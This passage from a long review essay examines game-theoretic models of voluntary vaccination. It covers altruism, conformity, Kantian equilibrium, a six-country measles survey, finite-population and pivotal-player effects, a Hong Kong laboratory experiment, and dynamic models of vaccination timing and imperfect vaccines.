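and the gap below the herd immunity threshold is (r − a)/((1 − r)R0). This gap shrinks in proportion to a. With an R0 of 15 and an r of 0.5, selfish parents stop at 86.7 per cent, and parents with an a of 0.25 stop at 90 per cent, halfway to the threshold.

If a is larger than r, coverage reaches the threshold and stays there. The infection is gone, but each vaccinated family knows that refusing would let one infection back in, and a times the harm of that infection is greater than the harm of the vaccine. Beyond the threshold, another vaccination protects nobody, so even a perfect altruist declines. If the vaccine is a tenth as harmful as the disease, everyone therefore needs to care only a tenth as much about strangers as about their own child. This calculation assumes that parents know how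 far the benefits of vaccination extend. A parent who thinks only of the people a child meets directly would count fewer prevented infections.

It also assumes that everyone is altruistic. Suppose half of all parents are altruists, who always vaccinate when coverage is below the threshold, and the other half are selfish. With an r of 0.1, the selfish parents vaccinate until total coverage reaches 92.6 per cent, the same as it would be without altruists. As with a partial mandate, the altruists don't raise total coverage until they outnumber the people who would have vaccinated anyway. The average level of altruism in a population can therefore be a poor guide to its coverage.

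Amann and Alyousuf find a weaker version of this crowding out in *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter?*, where people differ in how much an infection would harm them. Altruists in the model care about a circle of contacts, and their concern grows with the size of the circle and the vulnerability of its members. With the same vaccine cost as in their subsidy example, 49 per cent of people go unvaccinated if everyone is selfish, compared with an optimum of 40 per cent. If half the population are altruists with the right amount of concern, the unvaccinated share falls to the optimum. But only 20 per cent of altruists go unvaccinated, compared with 60 per cent of selfish people, who benefit from the lower risk.

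Altruism can push vaccination past the optimum in this model. If everyone has ten contacts of average vulnerability, a weight of 0.04 on each contact's losses is enough to reach the optimum. A weight of 0.1 reduces the unvaccinated share to 30 per cent, and the vaccinations beyond the optimum cost more than the illness they prevent. Amann and Alyousuf leave the satisfaction of helping others out of their measure of welfare, and acknowledge that including it could change this conclusion. The overshoot also depends on their assumption that risk has no herd immunity threshold, at which an altruist would see that further vaccination is useless.

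Shim, Chapman, Townsend and Galvani estimated the strength of altruism in *The influence of altruism on influenza vaccination decisions* (2012). According to Yale Scientific, a student magazine that interviewed Shim, they surveyed 427 university employees about their worry over catching influenza and over giving it to others. De Donder, Llavador and colleagues (2024), in *Nash versus Kant*, explain how the estimate works. Shim and colleagues related people's vaccination decisions to both perceived risks, and divided the effect of the risk to others by the effect of the risk to oneself. The result was 0.25. (Yale Scientific describes it as 75 per cent self-interest and 25 per cent altruism, which would be a ratio of one third.)

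Shim and colleagues then put this value into a game-theoretic model that used the risks their respondents perceived:

| Motive | Influenza vaccination coverage in the model |
|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 27% |
| Self-interest with the estimated altruism | 34% |
| Social optimum | 46% |

Altruism at the estimated strength closes a little over a third of the gap between self-interest and the optimum. At every level of altruism, coverage was higher when the model used perceived risks instead of true ones. De Donder and colleagues suggest that this is because people overestimate both their chance of infection and how long they would be infectious. These mistaken beliefs raised coverage by much less than the lack of altruism lowered it.

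The three coverage figures are results of the model, not observations. The estimate of 0.25 also depends on the assumption that worry about infecting others motivates people to vaccinate, based on a statistical association between the two. But people may say they have this worry only after they have been vaccinated, and conscientious people may both worry more and vaccinate more.

### Wanting to do what others do

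People may also care about fitting in. In the imitation models, parents copy someone whose choice turned out better. A parent who conforms follows the common choice because it is common, even if it is the worse one. Bodine-Baron, Nowak and colleagues (2013), in *Conforming and Non-conforming Peer Effects in Vaccination Decisions*, add this motive to the classical model. A person who vaccinates gains γp, where p is the coverage, and a person who declines gains γ(1 − p). The number γ is the strength of the wish to conform, measured against the harm of an infection. People then vaccinate if

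π(p) − r + γ(2p − 1) > 0.

The last term is positive when most people vaccinate and negative when most do not. Because conformity works against free-riding in this way, the game can have several stable outcomes. Full coverage is stable if γ is larger than r, and zero coverage is stable if γ is larger than π(0) − r, the private benefit of being the first to vaccinate. An outcome in between, where the two motives balance, can also be stable.

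Take an R0 of 5, for which the threshold is 80 per cent, and an r of 0.5. Without conformity, coverage is 60 per cent. With a γ of 0.6, the result depends on where coverage starts:

| Starting coverage | Coverage in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 33.3% | 0% |
| Between 33.3% and 91.7% | 75% |
| Above 91.7% | 100% |

Conformity makes herd immunity possible here even though people are selfish and the vaccine has drawbacks, but that immunity is fragile. If a scare reduces coverage from 100 to 90 per cent, the infection still cannot spread, yet coverage keeps falling until it reaches 75 per cent and the disease returns. Conformity also hinders a new vaccine. Nobody has taken it yet, so social pressure discourages people from getting it, and with these numbers nobody starts.

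The intermediate outcome is always below the herd immunity threshold. Bodine-Baron and colleagues prove that conformity raises coverage at this outcome only if self-interest alone would already bring it above the level at which social pressure changes direction, which is one half in this example. If fewer than half of people would choose a vaccine without social pressure, conformity lowers coverage further.

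In the classical model, a subsidy has to cover the vaccine's whole cost and continue indefinitely to keep coverage at the threshold. But with a γ of 0.6, a partial subsidy that reduces r from 0.5 to just below 0.36 removes the intermediate outcome and raises coverage from 75 to 100 per cent. The government can then withdraw the subsidy, because full coverage is stable at the original cost.

The subsidy may not make the population better off. Bodine-Baron and colleagues exclude the pleasure of conforming from social welfare because they expect health officials to ignore it. By that measure, the average loss is 0.425 at 75 per cent coverage, 0.4 at the threshold and 0.5 at full coverage. In this example the subsidy ends the disease but makes people worse off on average, because everyone then takes a vaccine half as bad as the disease.

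There is some evidence that peers influence vaccination. Bodine-Baron and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Rao and colleagues of influenza vaccination among students randomly assigned to university housing. Students' decisions resembled those of their peers, and random assignment makes it unlikely that this was only because similar students chose to live together. This influence need not be conformity, since vaccinated neighbours also pass on information. Amann and Alyousuf cite a 2014 model by Oraby and colleagues that uses social norms to explain both high and low coverage.

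### Asking what everyone should do

In a Nash equilibrium, each player considers whether they would do better by changing their choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The economist John Roemer has proposed an alternative in which players consider whether they would do better if everyone changed their choice in the same way. He calls the result a Kantian equilibrium, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only in ways one could want everyone to act.

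In the simplest case, everyone is identical, and each parent picks the vaccination probability that he or she would like all parents to use (De Donder, Llavador and colleagues, 2021, *A game-theoretic analysis of childhood vaccination behavior*, an earlier version of their paper). In the classical model, every parent picks p_c, because the average loss per child is lowest there.

Kantian parents are still selfish, because each wants only the best result for their own child. They reach the social optimum because they consider a different alternative from Nash parents. At the threshold, a Nash parent imagines declining alone, which would save the cost of the vaccine at no risk, while a Kantian parent imagines everyone vaccinating less often, which would bring the disease back. In the traffic example, a Kantian driver would take the main road about one evening in five.

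When parents differ, they no longer agree on a single probability. De Donder and colleagues therefore use what Roemer calls a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Each parent has a probability of vaccinating, and nobody wants to multiply all the probabilities by the same number, such as 1.1 or 0.9. (Probabilities cannot go above 1, so any that would exceed it stay at 1.)

If every probability is above zero and each parent strictly benefits when others vaccinate more, such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other set of probabilities would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Suppose there were such an improvement, and that the largest factor by which it raised any parent's probability were 1.2. Multiplying everyone's original probability by 1.2 would give that parent the same probability as in the improvement, and everyone else at least as high a probability.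 If anyone else's probability were higher than in the improvement, that parent would be strictly better off than in the improvement, and so better off than in the equilibrium. But in a Kantian equilibrium nobody gains from multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor. The supposed improvement must therefore itself multiply every probability by 1.2, so it cannot make anyone better off.

There is always another Kantian equilibrium, in which nobody vaccinates, because multiplying a vaccination rate of zero by any factor still gives zero. The proof excludes this equilibrium, but the Kantian rule itself does not prevent a population from getting stuck there.

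De Donder and colleagues say that Kantian parents do not believe their own choice can influence anyone else's, and they describe the rule as an ethical one. Its weakness is that a self-interested parent has no reason to follow it. We also cannot tell from coverage alone whether people follow it, because in the classical model altruists whose a is above r and Kantians with no altruism both bring coverage to exactly p_c.

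### The six-country study

De Donder, Llavador and colleagues compared the two kinds of equilibrium with survey data on measles vaccination (refereed version in the *Journal of Economics*, 2025). They surveyed adults aged 20 to 45 in Canada, France, Germany, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose countries where measles vaccination was voluntary or had been until recently, although American states require it for school, with exemptions.

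Respondents estimated the chance that the vaccine would cause a side effect, and the chance that measles would kill or severely disable a child who caught it. To show how bad they thought a side effect would be, they chose between a side effect for their child and an unrelated risk of death, first 1 per cent, then higher or lower. Someone who would accept a 1 per cent risk of death to avoid the side effect, but not a 5 per cent risk, considers the side effect between 1 and 5 per cent as bad as death.

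| Country | Respondents | Reported measles vaccination | Official coverage, five-year average | Mean estimate of the chance of a side effect | Median estimate of the chance that measles kills or disables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,052 | 88.9% | 89.6% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| France | 1,188 | 90.3% | 90.2% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Germany | 1,146 | 89.3% | 97% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Mexico | 1,063 | 96.8% | 86% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
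| United Kingdom | 1,054 | 89.2% | 92% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| United States | 1,210 | 82.9% | 91.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

From these beliefs they calculated how likely each respondent would be to vaccinate in a population of Nash players and in a population of Kantians. A Nash player vaccinates only if it benefits their own child. A Kantian for whom vaccination would be a net loss L still vaccinates with probability B/(B + L), where B measures how much the child's risk would fall if everyone vaccinated proportionally more often.

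Neither model fits everyone's behaviour, so De Donder and colleagues allowed for a "trembling hand", a chance that a person does the opposite of what the model prescribes. The less trembling a model needs to match the data, the better they consider its explanation. They repeated the calculation on 1,200 random resamples of each country's respondents. The Kantian model needed less trembling in all six countries, a difference significant at the 99.9 per cent level. The difference was roughly 10 to 20 percentage points in Mexico and mostly below 10 elsewhere.

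The Kantian model also predicted higher coverage than the Nash model in every country. In the 2021 version, its predictions were still below the reported vaccination rate everywhere except Canada and the United Kingdom. De Donder and colleagues called the differences between predicted and observed coverage "quite large".

This is good evidence that the Nash model, as De Donder and colleagues set it up, predicts too little vaccination, but much weaker evidence that parents reason as Kantians. By their own account, the Kantian model fits better because it gives every respondent a higher probability of vaccinating. A model with altruism or a stronger social norm would also raise the probabilities, but they did not test one. In 2021 they proposed a social norm as the actual explanation, with Kantian equilibrium as one precise version of that norm.

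Both models also include a bonus for vaccinating, which represents the satisfaction of following medical advice and doing what the neighbours do. On average, the bonus is worth as much as avoiding a 0.3 per cent chance of the child's death. In the models, an unvaccinated child in France has a 4 per cent risk of infection at 80 per cent coverage, and about a 0.012 per cent risk of death or severe disability, so the bonus counts 25 times as much as the disease. In the United States it counts nearly 150 times as much. The "Nash" parents who vaccinate at high coverage therefore do so mainly for the bonus, and a larger bonus would raise their coverage as well. De Donder and colleagues found that the two models fitted best with different bonuses, but they used the same one for both and checked other values.

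The bonus matters so much partly because respondents greatly overestimated the vaccine's dangers. De Donder and colleagues put the chance of its most severe side effect at one in ten million. Each respondent's expected harm from the vaccine is their estimate of the chance of a side effect multiplied by how bad they thought it would be. The average expected harm was between 1.7 and 5.4 times the harm of catching measles for certain, depending on the country. A minority with very high estimates pulls these averages up, but people with such beliefs would not vaccinate out of self-interest at any level of coverage.

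The infection risk is assumed to follow the curve (1 − p)^γ, where p is vaccination coverage. De Donder and colleagues chose this curve for its simplicity and fitted γ to recent measles cases, because they considered the SIR model unsuitable for small outbreaks that soon end. The fitted γ is about 2 in Europe and Mexico and 3.1 in the United States and Canada. The risk on this curve reaches zero only at 100 per cent coverage, so there is no herd immunity threshold. The comparison can therefore show whether people vaccinate more than Nash players would, but not whether they would reach herd immunity.

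The vaccination data are also uncertain. Reported vaccination was 11 percentage points above official coverage in Mexico and 8 or 9 points below it in Germany and the United States. Only about a third of respondents in Canada, Germany and the United States had become parents since 2011. De Donder and colleagues counted people without children who said they would have vaccinated a child, at least in their 2021 breakdown by political views.

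In a second survey, De Donder and colleagues asked people in the United States and France how they would react if herd immunity against a childhood illness were already well established. Among the respondents, 68 per cent of Americans and 58 per cent of French people said it would encourage them to vaccinate their own child, and only 6 and 7 per cent said it would discourage them. De Donder and colleagues regard these answers as support for the Kantian model. The answers contradict the Nash model, but they fit conformity better than Kantian behaviour. B in the formula for Kantian behaviour is smaller at high coverage (with the European curve, nearly two thirds smaller at 90 per cent than at 50), so a Kantian also has less reason to vaccinate once most others have. Respondents may instead take high coverage as a sign that the vaccine is safe.

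Some respondents gave reasons consistent with free-riding. Among people who had not vaccinated a child or would not do so, 31 per cent in the United States and 24 per cent in France said a very important reason was that high coverage would keep their child safe. Many more, 56 per cent in the United States and 62 per cent in France, gave the same importance to possible severe side effects.

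## When one person's choice matters: finite populations

The last section treated parents with different motives as a continuum, in which one more refusal leaves coverage unchanged. Real populations are finite. In a village of 30 families facing an infection with an R0 of 15, herd immunity requires 28 vaccinated children, and the village loses it if one of those 28 families refuses. Game theorists call a player pivotal if their choice decides whether the group reaches its threshold. A pivotal player has a selfish reason to vaccinate that the classical proof rules out.

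### How large the group can be

Suppose that n people decide once, all at the same time, and that n × p_c is a whole number. Suppose also that exactly this many vaccinate. The others run no risk, so they have no reason to change their minds. If one of the vaccinated had declined instead, coverage would be p_c − 1/n, and that person would face an infection risk of

π(p_c − 1/n) = 1 − 1/(R0(1/R0 + 1/n)) = R0/(n + R0).

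If r is below this figure, nobody gains by switching, so exact herd immunity is a Nash equilibrium. In the village the figure is 15/45, so the 28 families stick with their choice as long as the vaccine is less than a third as bad as the disease.

In the classical model, each vaccination below the threshold prevents one infection, so a single refusal at the threshold causes one. That infection falls at random on one of the n/R0 + 1 unvaccinated people, including the refuser. The refuser's chance of being infected is therefore 1/(n/R0 + 1), which simplifies to the formula R0/(n + R0). In a larger group, more people share the risk that the refusal creates, so a selfish person has less reason to worry about it.

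Solving for n gives the largest group in which the equilibrium holds:

n < R0(1 − r)/r.

With an R0 of 15, the limit is 135 people if r is 0.1 and about 15,000 if r is 0.001. For smallpox, with an R0 of 5 and the death risks that Bauch and colleagues assumed for the disease and its vaccine, the limit is about 1.5 million. The equilibrium fails in a large enough population however small r is, because R0/(n + R0) approaches zero as n grows.

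At the limit, the classical shortfall r/((1 − r)R0) is exactly one person. If everyone makes a definite choice, the number vaccinated at equilibrium is n × p* rounded up to a whole person. Treating the population as finite therefore adds less than one vaccination to the classical prediction, which is enough for herd immunity only where that prediction was less than one person short.

If n × p_c is not a whole number, the group needs the next whole number of vaccinations, and the pivotal person's risk is smaller than the formula gives. Forty families would need 38 vaccinations, and a pivotal family's risk would be 11 per cent, not 27 per cent.

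### Infection risk in a small town

This calculation applies a risk formula for large populations to small groups. The formula assumes that the infection is always circulating, but measles circulates continuously only in large cities. Conlan and Grenfell (2007), in *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, cite a minimum population of 250,000 to 500,000 for measles to persist in urban communities. In smaller places, measles dies out between epidemics and returns from outside. In a town of 15,000, the risk of going unvaccinated therefore depends on how often someone brings the infection in and how far it then spreads.

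The risk also stays above zero at the threshold if cases arrive from outside. In *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky studied outbreaks that begin with one case when each case infects one other on average. The average size of these outbreaks grows with the cube root of the number of susceptible people. At the threshold for an R0 of 15, the town has 1,000 unvaccinated people, so one imported case leads to about ten infections, and each unvaccinated person has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being infected. If r is 0.001, that risk is high enough to justify vaccinating even though the town has herd immunity.

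One refusal makes almost no difference to this risk. For 1,000 susceptible people, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky find much the same kind of outbreak whenever each case infects between about 0.9 and 1.1 others. In this town, that range corresponds to 900 to 1,100 unvaccinated people. If infections arrive regularly, self-interest may well raise vaccination past the threshold in a small town, but this would be because of the imported risk, since hardly anyone's choice would be pivotal in the way the formula assumes.

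### People who decide together

A person can also have a noticeable effect on coverage by acting with others, as when a religious community follows its leaders. *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* considers a share ε of the population whose members change their probability of vaccinating together. At equilibrium, no such group gains from a small change, and

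π(p) − r − επ′(p)(1 − p) = 0,

where π′(p) is the slope of the risk curve. The slope is negative, so the last term adds to the reasons for vaccinating. It measures how much the group's vaccinations protect its own unvaccinated members. The paper proves that coverage rises with ε if the risk falls steeply at first and then levels off. It stays below the threshold, however, because the paper assumes a smooth curve, which is flat by the time it reaches zero. The last few vaccinations before the threshold then protect almost nobody.

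The classical curve is still falling steeply when it reaches zero. With that curve, the condition gives

p = 1 − (1 − ε)/((1 − r)R0),

which is the formula for altruists with ε in place of their concern for others, a. If a tenth of the population acts as one selfish group, it chooses as altruists would who care a tenth as much about strangers as about themselves. Herd immunity is an equilibrium if ε is at least r. Whether acting together can close the gap completely thus depends on the shape of the risk curve just below the threshold, where small populations follow the classical curve least well.

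### Who gets to free-ride

Even where exact herd immunity is an equilibrium, identical people have to divide into vaccinators and free-riders to reach it. In the village, 28 families must vaccinate and two need not. Every family would like to be one of those two, and nothing in the game determines which of the 435 possible pairs it will be. If three families skip vaccination, each expecting to be one of the two, the village misses the threshold.

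The families could draw lots to decide which 28 vaccinate. Each of the 28 would be pivotal and would have a selfish reason to comply, so no enforcement would be needed. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, analyse such arrangements for group projects in general, where an organiser can recommend actions but cannot compel or pay anyone. In one, the organiser asks who is willing to help and randomly picks exactly as many volunteers as the project requires. The volunteers comply because they know that the project fails if any one of them drops out. For vaccination, such a lottery works only in groups below the size limit, because in a larger group the people who drew a vaccination would do better to refuse.

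Agreeing on a lottery is also voluntary, and people may hope that others will do it. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, model people who first decide whether to join a negotiation over a public good and then bargain with the others who joined. The equilibrium can be fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate that equilibrium.

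### Leaving it to chance

Without any organisation, identical people have no way to take different roles, so the natural equilibrium to consider is one in which everybody vaccinates with the same probability, x. People choose at random only if both options are equally good. The infection risk, averaged over the number j of other people who happen to vaccinate, must therefore equal r:

Σ C(n − 1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(n − 1 − j) π(j/n) = r.

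The sum runs from j = 0 to M − 1, where M is the number of vaccinations needed for herd immunity, and C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from the other n − 1. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017) derive this equation in *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games* and solve it for small groups. They find that coverage falls as the group grows if M stays the same. But for a given disease, M grows in proportion to n, so keeping M the same means that their larger groups face a less contagious disease. For example, one vaccination is enough in a group of five only if R0 is at most 1.25, and in a group of ten only if it is at most 1.11.

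In this equilibrium, herd immunity happens only by chance. The table gives approximate solutions for R0 = 15 and r = 0.001, all calculated with the large-population risk formula. For these values, the herd immunity threshold is 93.333 per cent and the classical p* is 93.327 per cent.

| Population | Average coverage | Chance of herd immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 93.63% | 93% |
| 1 million | 93.341% | 62% |
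| 10 million | 93.328% | 24% |
| 100 million | 93.327% | 0.4% |

In the two smaller populations, average coverage is above the threshold because the vaccine is so safe that it is worth getting vaccinated in case too few others do by chance. In larger populations luck matters less, and coverage settles at p*. With a less attractive vaccine, the chance of herd immunity declines at much smaller population sizes. If r is 0.1, it is already below one in 1,000 in a population of 15,000.

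Economists have studied a related game in which a group obtains a public good, such as a bridge, only if enough members contribute. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) show that larger groups are less likely to succeed when members choose at random and the number of contributors needed is fixed at two or more. They note that if success requires a fixed share of the group, equilibria with random choice seem to disappear in large populations, leaving only those in which particular people contribute. Battaglini and Palfrey let the cost of contributing vary from person to person and find that above a certain size, an unorganised group that needs a fixed share of contributors fails completely.

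Vaccination has the opposite result. A vaccine protects its recipient even if they are not pivotal, so the equilibrium with random choice survives in large populations, with coverage near p* instead of zero. The equilibrium with exactly enough vaccinators disappears, because one missing vaccination causes a single infection among many unvaccinated people, whereas one missing contributor leaves everyone without the bridge. Ntais and Talias measure the private benefit of vaccination by how much one more vaccination reduces the infection risk in the population. This measure suits the bridge better than the vaccine because it leaves out the recipient's own immunity. In a large population, it would imply that no selfish person ever vaccinates.

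### An experiment with groups of eight

In *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* (2020), Wooyoung Lim and Pengfei Zhang tested the equilibrium with random choice in a laboratory in Hong Kong. Their main experiment had 384 students in 16 sessions, with four sessions for each of four treatments. After a practice round, the students played 20 rounds, and a computer put them into new groups of eight each round.

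The instructions did not mention vaccines. Each group was a village where everyone started green and could turn red. For 5 units of experimental money, a player could buy a shield that gave complete protection. The classical formula determined an unshielded player's risk of turning red from how many of the other seven players had bought a shield. With an R0 of 2, for example, the risk was 50 per cent if none of the others had a shield, 20 per cent if three had, and zero if four or more had. Players started each round with 80 units, and their pay depended on one round drawn at random. They earned about 14 US dollars on average, including a fee for turning up.

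The treatments differed in R0 and in the loss from turning red. The predictions in the table are for the equilibrium in which everyone buys with the same probability.

| Treatment | R0 | Shields needed | Loss from turning red | r | Players buying: predicted | Players buying: observed | Herd immunity: predicted | Herd immunity: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.625 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 9% |
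| 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 0.125 | 52% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 0.3125 | 68% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 80 | 0.0625 | 89% | 74% | 95% | 67% |

Here r is the price of the shield divided by the loss from turning red. Lim and Zhang use the same letter for benefit divided by cost, so a high r favours vaccination in their paper. Their values of 1 and 5 also leave out the length of the illness, so they are not exact inverses of the values in the table.

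Players responded to incentives in the predicted direction. For a given R0, herd immunity was more common when infection was more costly, and for a given relative benefit as Lim and Zhang define it, players bought more shields when R0 was higher. The sizes of these effects fit the predictions less well. Herd immunity required six shields in Treatment 4 and only four in Treatment 2, and purchases did not rise enough to make up the difference, so it was less common in Treatment 4, contrary to the prediction. In Treatment 1, about a quarter of decisions were to buy a shield for 5 units, although the expected loss without one was at most 4. In Treatment 4, about a quarter of decisions were not to buy, although a player without a shield would lose about 20 units on average, four times its price, if the others bought at the observed rate. Groups in that treatment missed herd immunity more often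 than self-interest would predict, so free-riding by players who calculated correctly cannot explain the difference. Inexact choice could explain it, since it pulls the buying rate towards 50 per cent, as it did in three of the four treatments.

Lim and Zhang also use the results to reject the equilibria in which exactly enough players buy, which would produce herd immunity every time. They state that every treatment has such equilibria, but Treatment 1 does not. A pivotal player there who goes without a shield has a 20 per cent chance of losing 8 units, an expected loss of 1.6, which is less than the 5 units a shield costs. The low rate of herd immunity in that treatment is therefore not evidence against coordination. In the other three treatments the pivotal player's expected loss is 8, 5.3 and 26.7 units, so the equilibria exist, but the players did not reach them reliably.

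Herd immunity was about as common as it would have been if everyone had bought shields independently at the observed rate, which would give 10, 74, 32 and 66 per cent. But players met a new group every round and could not talk, so they had almost no chance to settle into roles. The totals also don't show that individuals chose at random, because random grouping would produce similar figures if some students always bought a shield and others never did.

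In four further sessions, Lim and Zhang changed Treatment 3 so that the risk fell in a straight line as more players bought shields. The risk was the same as before when nobody or six players had shields, but lower in between. A player with five protected neighbours had a 12.5 per cent risk without a shield, compared with 33.3 per cent on the classical curve. The predicted chance of herd immunity fell from 50 to 14 per cent, and players bought shields and reached herd immunity significantly less often than in Treatment 3. Lim and Zhang conclude that the bulge in the classical curve plays a key role in eliminating an epidemic. A simpler reading is that people buy more protection when going without it is riskier. The straight line also removes the equilibrium at the threshold, because a pivotal player's expected loss is only 2 units.

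They argue from these results that mandatory vaccination is not always necessary to reach the social optimum. They say voluntary vaccination can come close to eliminating any disease if its benefit to the individual is large enough compared with its cost, and they therefore recommend that governments concentrate on subsidies, information campaigns and safer vaccines. The paper came out in May 2020 and opens with a question about COVID-19. According to the university's page on *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, the World Health Organization received a copy because the paper might be relevant to policy.

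The claim that groups come close to herd immunity agrees with the classical model, in which the shortfall shrinks towards zero as r does. Results from groups of eight do not establish that a country would reach the threshold. At the experiment's prices, the equilibrium with exactly enough vaccinators exists only in groups of fewer than 14 people in Treatment 2, up to 8 in Treatment 3 and fewer than 60 in Treatment 4. The result does not extend to much larger groups when players choose at random. With the costs and R0 of Treatment 4, the predicted chance of herd immunity is then 95 per cent for eight players, about 14 per cent for 1,000 and less than one in 10,000 for a town of 10,000.

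## When people can wait, and when vaccines are imperfect

Players in the Hong Kong experiment, like parents in the classical model, chose once whether to take a vaccine that protected completely. But adults who can get vaccinated in any month of an epidemic can wait to see how the danger develops, and many vaccines protect only partly. Being able to wait mainly affects the claim that voluntary coverage falls short of the social optimum. An imperfect vaccine can change the structure of the game, because one person's vaccination may then encourage others to get vaccinated.

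### A market that reaches the optimum

Francis (1997), in *Dynamic epidemiology and the market for vaccinations*, compared static models of vaccination with dynamic ones, in which events unfold over time. In a special case of the dynamic models, he found no externality, meaning no effect on other people that the market doesn't account for. Chen and Toxvaerd list the five assumptions behind this result: people are identical, they live forever, they can take the vaccine at any time, the vaccine is perfect, and nobody recovers from the infection.

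Suppose that the vaccine costs c, that an infection costs L in total, and that people discount later losses at a rate d per year, as if they were paying interest. Putting off vaccination for a short time saves interest at the rate dc. Meanwhile, infection strikes at the rate βi, where i is the infected share of the population. An infected person loses L but no longer has to pay for the vaccine, so the net loss is L − c. Waiting is worthwhile as long as dc is greater than βi(L − c), that is, as long as

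i < dc/(β(L − c)).

Because nobody recovers, the infected share never falls, and a person who has reason to vaccinate today will still have reason to tomorrow. The formula doesn't depend on other people's plans, so identical people have the same critical prevalence, and everyone who is still healthy vaccinates when the infection reaches it. If the vaccine costs a tenth as much as the infection, d is 3 per cent and β is 2 per year, they vaccinate when one person in 600 is infected.

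Chen and Toxvaerd prove the result for a population of three, one of whom is infected from the start. In each period, an unvaccinated person catches the infection with a probability equal to the infected share of the other two. Suppose an infection causes a loss of 1 in every period from when it begins, and each period of delay reduces a loss to nine tenths of its value. The total loss is then 10 if the infection begins now, or 9 if it begins next period.

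If both of the others are infected, a healthy person is certain to be next, and vaccinates if the vaccine costs less than 9. If only one is infected, vaccinating now costs c. Waiting one period and vaccinating then, if still healthy, costs

0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × c) = 4.5 + 0.45c.

If c is below 8.18, each healthy person does better by vaccinating immediately than by waiting, so both do. The other healthy person's decision doesn't affect this choice, because that person cannot infect anyone before the next period, when the vaccine will still be available. If c is between 8.18 and 9, both wait, and if one is infected first, the other vaccinates. If c is above 9, neither ever vaccinates.

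A planner who minimises the total loss would make the same choices. When both people vaccinate, neither needs the other's protection. When both wait, vaccinating one of them immediately would help the other too little to justify it. If vaccination carries a loss of 8.5, for example, vaccinating immediately instead of waiting would raise the recipient's total loss by 0.23 and lower the other person's by 0.09. The benefit to the other person is small because they can still get the vaccine if the danger increases.

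### Five ways to break the result

Chen and Toxvaerd then relax the five assumptions one at a time, and in each case they find vaccine costs at which free choice is no longer optimal. The table gives ranges of such costs for the three-person model, with infection still costing 1 per period. In all of these ranges, nobody vaccinates at the start under free choice. But if infected people can recover, or if one of the two healthy people will never vaccinate, a healthy person may still vaccinate later, once the other has caught the infection.

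| Change to the model | Range of vaccine costs | What a planner would do at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people have an even chance of recovery each period | 1.21 to 1.41 | Vaccinate one person |
| The vaccine reduces the risk in each period by two thirds | 1.78 to 1.92 | Vaccinate both |
| One of the two healthy people will never vaccinate | 8.18 to 8.52 | Vaccinate the other |
| The vaccine is available only at the start | 8.42 to 8.66 | Vaccinate one person |
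| Life lasts three periods, without discounting | 1.375 to 1.5 | Vaccinate one person |

If infected people can recover, waiting may make the vaccine unnecessary, since the infected person may recover before infecting anyone. How long the danger lasts then depends on whether the other healthy person catches the infection and prolongs it. A short life has a similar effect, because a person infected near the end of life loses little. People who have waited may therefore no longer find the vaccine worth getting, and their risk depends on what others did earlier.

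If the vaccine is available only at the start, classical free-riding returns. When the cost is between 8.18 and 8.42, exactly one of the two vaccinates in equilibrium, and the other relies on that protection.

When people differ, nobody's best choice depends on what others do, but the outcome can still be inefficient because someone who declines vaccination ignores the danger to a neighbour who will never vaccinate. Francis believed that his efficiency result also held when people differ, but Chen and Toxvaerd give a counterexample.

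An imperfect vaccine leaves vaccinated people able to infect each other, and this can create the true prisoner's dilemma that a perfect vaccine cannot. At a cost of 1.85, each healthy person's expected losses are:

| | The other vaccinates | The other declines |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate | 8.35 | 8.75 |
| Decline | 8.28 | 8.42 |

Declining is better whatever the other person does, yet both would lose less if both vaccinated.

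Most of these ranges are narrow, and outside them free choice may still be optimal. Chen and Toxvaerd stress that the five assumptions are sufficient for efficiency but not necessary. They also doubt that all five hold in any real case, and regard this as an argument for some public intervention. The ideal subsidy would have to change with the number of people infected, which would make it difficult to administer.

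### Efficiency without herd immunity

Francis's theorem is about the social optimum, and a market can reach that optimum and still leave everyone infected. If the vaccine in the three-person model costs more than 9, nobody takes it and both healthy people eventually catch the infection, but the planner would not intervene.

If the vaccine is cheap enough, everyone who is still healthy takes it and transmission stops. This is consistent with the classical argument, because an infected person who neither recovers nor dies can go on infecting others without limit, so R0 is infinite and the herd immunity threshold is 100 per cent. Even the last unvaccinated person is still at risk, and so has a selfish reason to vaccinate.

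Chen and Toxvaerd assume a closed population, which avoids Philipson's argument that a private market cannot eradicate a disease. With births and deaths, the argument would apply again, because prevalence would fall below the critical level as infected people died. They cite work by Gersovitz in which a planner who counts future generations disagrees with people who consider only themselves, and they conjecture that the two would agree if people cared about their own descendants.

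### An epidemic already under way

Prevalence also matters when a new vaccine arrives in the middle of an epidemic. In *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Epidemic Diseases*, Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues model a single campaign that gives all doses at once. Infected people recover, and nobody is born or dies during the epidemic. Under these conditions, everyone still susceptible may buy a perfect vaccine, even knowing that all the others are buying it.

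Suppose that all susceptible people but one have been vaccinated, and let I0 be the share of the population infected when the vaccine arrives. Those people will infect nobody else, except perhaps the person who declined. Each of them has on average R0 contacts of the kind that would transmit the infection before recovering. The person who declined can therefore expect R0 × I0 such contacts, and escapes all of them with probability e^(−R0 × I0). If the vaccine sells at its cost of production, everyone buys it if and only if

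1 − e^(−R0 × I0) > r,

where r is the relative vaccination cost.

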